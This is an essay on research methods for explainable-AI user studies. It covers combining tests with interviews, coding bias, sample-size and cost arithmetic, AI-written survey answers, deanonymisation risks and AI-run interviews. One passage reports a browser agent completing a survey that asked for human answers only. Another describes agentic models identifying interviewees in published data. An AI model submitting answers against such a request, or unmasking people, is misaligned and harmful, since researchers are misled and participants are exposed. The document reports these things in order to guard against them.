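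Tests and interviews often share flaws. The same team usually writes both, and people who struggle with the language will do badly on both. *Coping with Death Among Nurses in Ecuador*, a study outside XAI, built its interview questions from the items of its questionnaire. This made the answers easy to compare, but it also made the interviews less likely to reveal topics that the questionnaire had missed.

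This objection weakens the case for triangulation but doesn't defeat it. Campbell and Fiske accepted that independence is a matter of degree, and a researcher can increase it. In the loan study, somebody who hasn't seen the test could write the interview guide. Participants could also change a refused application until the system approves it, a task that needs little reading and no talking.

### When the methods measure different things

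Predicting a decision and explaining it are different abilities, so a person can do one without the other. The opinions people express can also depend on the method used to collect them. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* gives the example of a structured interview that conflicts with a focus group, possibly because people express different views in private and in public. If this objection is right, Dev's wrong account doesn't show that his score was wrong, and a disagreement between methods never refutes either one.

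The objection is correct about many disagreements, but it applies equally to agreement. If a test score and a verbal report measure different things, a match between them doesn't confirm either one. Researchers therefore can't treat matches as confirmation and conflicts as a richer picture of the same people, because then no result could count against their conclusions.

Researchers can solve this by stating each claim precisely before they collect data. A wrong account like Dev's counts against the claim "Participants know the system's rule", but it doesn't refute "Participants can predict the system's decisions", which is about performance. The evidence for a claim such as "Applicants feel judged by the chart" comes only from the interviews, and researchers should say so in the report.

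Some researchers argue that quantitative and qualitative methods can't be combined because they rest on incompatible philosophies. Denzin reports that others consider this view largely discredited, because researchers have combined the methods successfully. The objection still partly applies to reflexive thematic analysis, whose codes can help explain a score but are poor evidence that the score is accurate.

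### Choosing quotations to suit the scores

Knowing participants' test scores can bias how a researcher interprets their verbal reports. A researcher who knows that Carla scored 11 may interpret her phrase "low income and big debts" as a precise rule, but treat the same words from Esther as a lucky phrase. Even if the coding is honest, a report can quote only the three participants whose comments fit their scores and omit the other five.

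The most direct way to keep coders from adjusting their codes to match the test scores is to hide the scores while they code the transcripts. A colleague can keep the scores in a separate file, replace names with random numbers and remove remarks such as "I got most of those wrong". Coders should judge each participant's stated rule from a part of the session in which nobody discusses the test answers. Even then, they may guess who did well.

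The team should also fix the comparison rule in advance. For the loan study, they could define a high score as at least 10 out of 12, and a correct account as one in which the participant names both conditions and says that both must apply. *Protocol for a mixed methods process evaluation for a randomised controlled trial*, which describes plans for a study of osteoporosis medicines, defines agreement, partial agreement, silence and dissonance in advance. Its definitions leave some room for judgement, since "some overlap" between findings could count as partial agreement in many cases. A few worked examples, written before the data arrive, would reduce this ambiguity.

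Two people should then sort the findings separately and record where they differ. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* follows a six-step procedure that includes this step. In the loan study, one person might label the result about the chart covering a single applicant "partial agreement", while the other labels it "contradiction" because six people went on to apply the chart to other applicants. Publishing both judgements, along with the number of people in each of the four combinations, lets readers decide for themselves.

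## Choosing methods for the purpose, sample and budget

Few teams have the budget to test and interview every participant and double-code all the responses, so they have to decide what to leave out. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024), a guide based on a review of user studies, recommends deciding on the objective and the target group before choosing how to collect data. In the refused loan example, the bank might have any of four purposes, and each needs a different study.

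| Purpose | Is a test alone enough? | Verbal evidence to add | Claim the result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank two explanation methods | Usually | One open question after the test | People like these answered more of these questions correctly with A than with B |
| Find out why an explanation fails | No | Thinking aloud, then reasons for particular answers | These misreadings occur |
| Check that someone is fit to oversee the system | No | Reasons for a few decisions | This person met the standard on cases like these |
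| Learn how affected people see the system | No | Interviews, plus a few factual questions | Some of the people affected hold these views |

Researchers who want to rank two explanation methods need to assign people to them at random and give everyone the same test. An open question helps identify people who predict the AI's outputs well but use the wrong rule.

Low test scores don't show a developer what to fix. One of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in a chart, so they ignored it and missed the information it contained. A developer who had only this person's test score would not have known this and might have tried to add information that was already there.

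Checking whether someone is fit to oversee an AI is harder because the result is about one person, not a group average. If a bank employee must get 16 of 20 questions right to pass, someone who would get 70% right in the long run still has a 24% chance of passing. With 40 questions and the same 80% pass mark, the chance falls to about 11%. The test should include cases where the AI is wrong, and the employee should explain some of their decisions to overrule it. Verheyden and colleagues found that participants often identified the worst-off group without understanding the metrics, and they also recommend checking understanding before people make higher-stakes decisions.

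In a study of people affected by an AI system, most of the evidence comes from interviews. Factual questions help researchers tell whether participants object to something the system does or to something they wrongly believe it does.

### How many people

The 95% margin of error for a percentage is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of people and n is the sample size. If half of the participants know that the chart covers only one applicant, the margin is ±18 points with 30 people and ±7 with 200. Comparisons need more people. If researchers split the 200 between two explanations, the margin on the difference is ±14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% on a single question, they would need about 150 people in each group.

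Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed. Xuan and colleagues asked ten, and calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six groups to detect a medium-sized effect. Many studies are far smaller. Of the purely quantitative studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 21 (51%) had 16 or fewer participants. A sample of 16 gives a margin of error of about ±25 percentage points.

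When experts are scarce, researchers can show every participant all the explanations, so that each person serves as their own comparison. According to Rong and colleagues, about 30% of XAI user studies do this, including one with only five radiologists. Researchers should vary the order of the explanations, since people may improve with practice or get tired.

Interviews need a different calculation. The chance that a view held by a share p of people comes up at least once in n interviews is

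1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A view held by 10% of people has a 65% chance of coming up in 10 interviews and a 96% chance in 30. This assumes that everyone who holds the view mentions it, so the real chances are lower. Xuan and colleagues stopped after nine interviews because the later ones added little new. That is reasonable evidence that they had found the common misreadings, but a misreading made by one person in ten would have had a 39% chance of being missed.

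Both formulas also assume a random sample. People who answer a flyer or join a survey website may differ from loan applicants in ways that a larger sample won't correct.

### Researcher hours

The estimates below are for 30 one-hour interviews and a 200-person online test that includes three open questions. Each interview includes 45 minutes of recorded speech, so there are 22.5 hours of recorded speech in total.

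| Task | 30 interviews | 200-person test |
|---|---|---|
| Write and pilot the questions | 15 hours | 35 hours |
| Build the online survey | 0 | 10 |
| Recruit people and answer messages | 15 (30 minutes each) | 5 |
| Hold the sessions | 30 | 0 |
| Correct transcripts or check response quality | 45 (2 hours per hour of speech) | 10 (3 minutes each) |
| Code or mark | 67.5 (3 hours per hour of speech) | 10 (1 minute per open answer) |
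| Second coder or marker | 13.5 (a fifth of the interviews) | 1 (a tenth of the answers) |
| Analyse the results | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 216 | 91 |

These are rough assumptions, and the coding time is the least certain. If coding took six hours per hour of speech, the interviews would need 297 hours. The work needed to add one more person differs much more than the totals do. Another interview adds about 5.7 hours, and another online participant adds about 6 minutes.

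A small interview study can cost less in participant payments than a large online one. Xuan and colleagues paid $30 for an interview of 70 to 90 minutes and $6.10 for a 15-minute online study. At those rates, 30 interviews would cost $900 and 200 online participants would cost $1,220, before any recruitment platform fees.

### Whose understanding each method misses

An interview can make people who are less fluent, or less comfortable talking, seem to understand less than they do. An applicant speaking her second language may know exactly why the bank refused her but say only "income, too low". Researchers can let people answer in their first language, point at the chart, or edit an application instead of describing the change.

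A written test has the same effect on people who are unused to tests or graphs. If an applicant can't read a bar chart, she will fail questions about the loan system even if someone has explained the system to her clearly. A question about an unrelated chart, such as monthly rainfall, would show whether she has trouble with charts in general. A researcher could also read the questions aloud.

Online studies exclude some of these people through their eligibility rules. Xuan and colleagues required a desktop computer and a 95% approval rating from earlier online studies, while Verheyden and colleagues required fluent English. These rules are sensible for getting usable data, but the participants are probably better at online questionnaires than the average loan applicant.

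People who are wary of the interviewer may say little or give the answers they think the interviewer wants. A loan applicant who thinks the interviewer works for the bank has good reason to keep her objections to herself. It helps if the interviewer is independent of the bank and tells her clearly that the interview won't affect her loan. She might answer an anonymous test more freely, but it will record her objections only if it includes questions about them.

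Some groups are missing from both kinds of study. Only three of the 82 studies in the healthcare review looked at how people used explanations about a health condition they had experienced.

### Answers written by AI

Online participants can now ask a chatbot to answer open questions for them. Estimates of how many do so vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and 34% reported using AI to help with open questions. Most of those did so only occasionally, according to *AI in Surveys*, a summary of the research, so the share who use it in any one study should be lower.

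*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for repeated pasting and also asked people whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older recruitment website. With only 50 people from Prolific, the true share there could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

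AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the tool.

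In a knowledge test, researchers may mistake a chatbot's answers for participants' understanding. In the keystroke study, flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If 9% of a sample gained that much, the average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations. An equal rise in both groups mainly makes a real difference harder to detect, and by the study's estimate, researchers could need up to 30% more participants. But a written explanation is easier to paste into a chatbot than a chart, so in a comparison of the two, AI use could also make the written explanation look better than it is.

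AI-written answers can distort coding too. The answers Xu and Malkin flagged as AI-written covered a median of four themes, compared with one for other answers. If researchers measured depth of understanding by counting coded segments, chatbot answers would therefore tend to score higher.

Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI, asking at the end whether they did, and recording when they paste text. When the researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none in 50, though chance could explain a difference that small. Blocking paste was less promising. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In February 2026 the researchers also tried the survey on three browser agents. When the survey asked for human answers only, two agents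 refused every time and the third completed it in 7 of 30 attempts, though newer agents may behave differently.

Prolific sells its own checks for AI-written answers. It says that 98.7% of the answers they flag are AI-written, and that their false positive rate is 0.6%. The first figure depends on what share of participants use AI. If 9% do and the checks wrongly flag 0.6% of the rest, at most 94% of the flags will be correct.

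Researchers also have to decide what to do with answers that may have been written by AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had seen AI-written answers in their data. Of those 44, 57% had excluded such answers and 27% had kept them with a label. Labelling seems the better default. In the study of Prolific users, the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express thoughts, so deleting these answers may remove people who understand the system but find writing hard. If the answers are labelled, researchers can report results with and without them.

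### Privacy and comparing studies

Recordings and transcripts are harder to anonymise than test scores. An applicant explaining why she was refused may mention her job, her employer and the year she moved house, and AI systems can now search the web for someone who matches. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of these interviews with scientists and linked six to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

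*AgentDoxx* (2026) reports an attempt to identify individuals in all 1,250 cases. A first pass named someone with high confidence in 61 of them, or about 5%. The dataset contains no true identities, so the researchers couldn't confirm how many names were right. Even a wrong match could harm somebody, though.

Removing names is therefore not enough. Researchers can delete recordings once someone has checked the transcripts, and publish codes and short passages that participants have approved. Online tests also carry some risk if they log keystrokes or IP addresses. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that checks based on IP addresses need careful assessment under EU data protection rules.

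Keeping transcripts private makes it harder for others to check the coding. Test scores are also hard to compare, because most teams write their own questions. Verheyden and colleagues knew of no shared guidelines for writing such tests. Of the 33 papers in the healthcare review that evaluated understanding, 17 relied only on self-ratings, and just two used questionnaires to test how people thought the system worked.

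One partial solution is to start from a common list of things people want to know. Xuan and colleagues based their question types on the XAI Question Bank, which other studies have also used. Researchers can also publish every question with its marking scheme and the share of correct answers, including the share among people who saw no explanation. Another team could then reuse some of the questions and compare results directly.

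### Between a test and an interview

The cheapest middle option is to put open questions in an online test. Six of the nine FairAware questions were open, and 70 people took the test twice, giving 840 open answers. Marking these at one minute each would take 14 hours. The main weakness is that nobody can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague.

Researchers can also test everyone and then interview a few people chosen by their answers. By the estimates above, a 200-person test followed by 12 interviews would take about 204 hours, slightly less than 30 interviews alone. Researchers can't use these 12 interviews to estimate how common each reason for an error is, because they chose the people for their unusual answers. They also need permission to contact people again, and those who agree may be more comfortable talking than those who don't.

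An AI system can also run the interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or one of two trained but non-expert interviewers. The students knew which they would get. The chats were about asking for help with their studies, not about XAI.

| | AI interviewer (20 people) | Human interviewer (21 people) |
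|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviewer collected 65% more text than the human interviewers by asking more questions. Answer length and specificity did not differ statistically significantly, but the study was too small to show that AI and human interviewers were equally good. Human interviewers could have drawn out answers that were up to about 0.7 points more specific. The AI also repeated questions and produced irrelevant text on the first day, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system.

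Both kinds of chat produced little material. The AI chats produced an average of 3,244 characters, or about 600 words, whereas half an hour of speech can contain around 4,000 words. Asking many questions also has drawbacks as well as benefits in an XAI study, because repeated requests for reasons can lead people to invent them.

Guven and colleagues ran a small language model on their own computers, so the interviews were not shared with outside companies. A more capable model would probably ask better follow-up questions, but using one often means sending transcripts to the company that runs it.

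*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive topics, where people might give a human interviewer the answer that sounds best, but advises against them when emotion or complex follow-up questions are central. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers only for short, focused, low-risk work with human oversight. By these standards, an AI could reasonably ask 200 people why they gave one particular answer, but a person should interview the applicants who feel the bank has treated them unfairly.

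### A checklist for published studies

Some published studies fail basic checks. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their claims with people, and 13 of them did not report how many took part. Many of the 128 only asked participants whether something was explainable, or compared an explanation with an obviously worse one.

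The checklist below uses *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) as an example. In the study, 20 people used DashAI, software for building AI models without programming. Half saw three types of explanation one after another, and half saw them together.

| Question to ask | Answer for the DashAI study |
|---|---|
| Do the participants resemble the people who will use the explanations? | Largely. Ten were novices and ten were experts, and the software is for both |
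| How did the study measure understanding? | By task success and ratings, with no separate knowledge test |
| Could people succeed without understanding? | Possibly on some tasks, such as opening the explanation page |
| Did a comparison group see no explanation? | No, so the study can't show that explanations "improved" confidence, as it concludes |
| How precise are the results? | 16 of 20 people (80%) completed the hardest task, which is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92% |
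| How did the researchers analyse what people said? | They held short interviews, but the results include no quotations or coding method |
| Can readers see the questions? | Yes, the tasks and questionnaires are in appendices |
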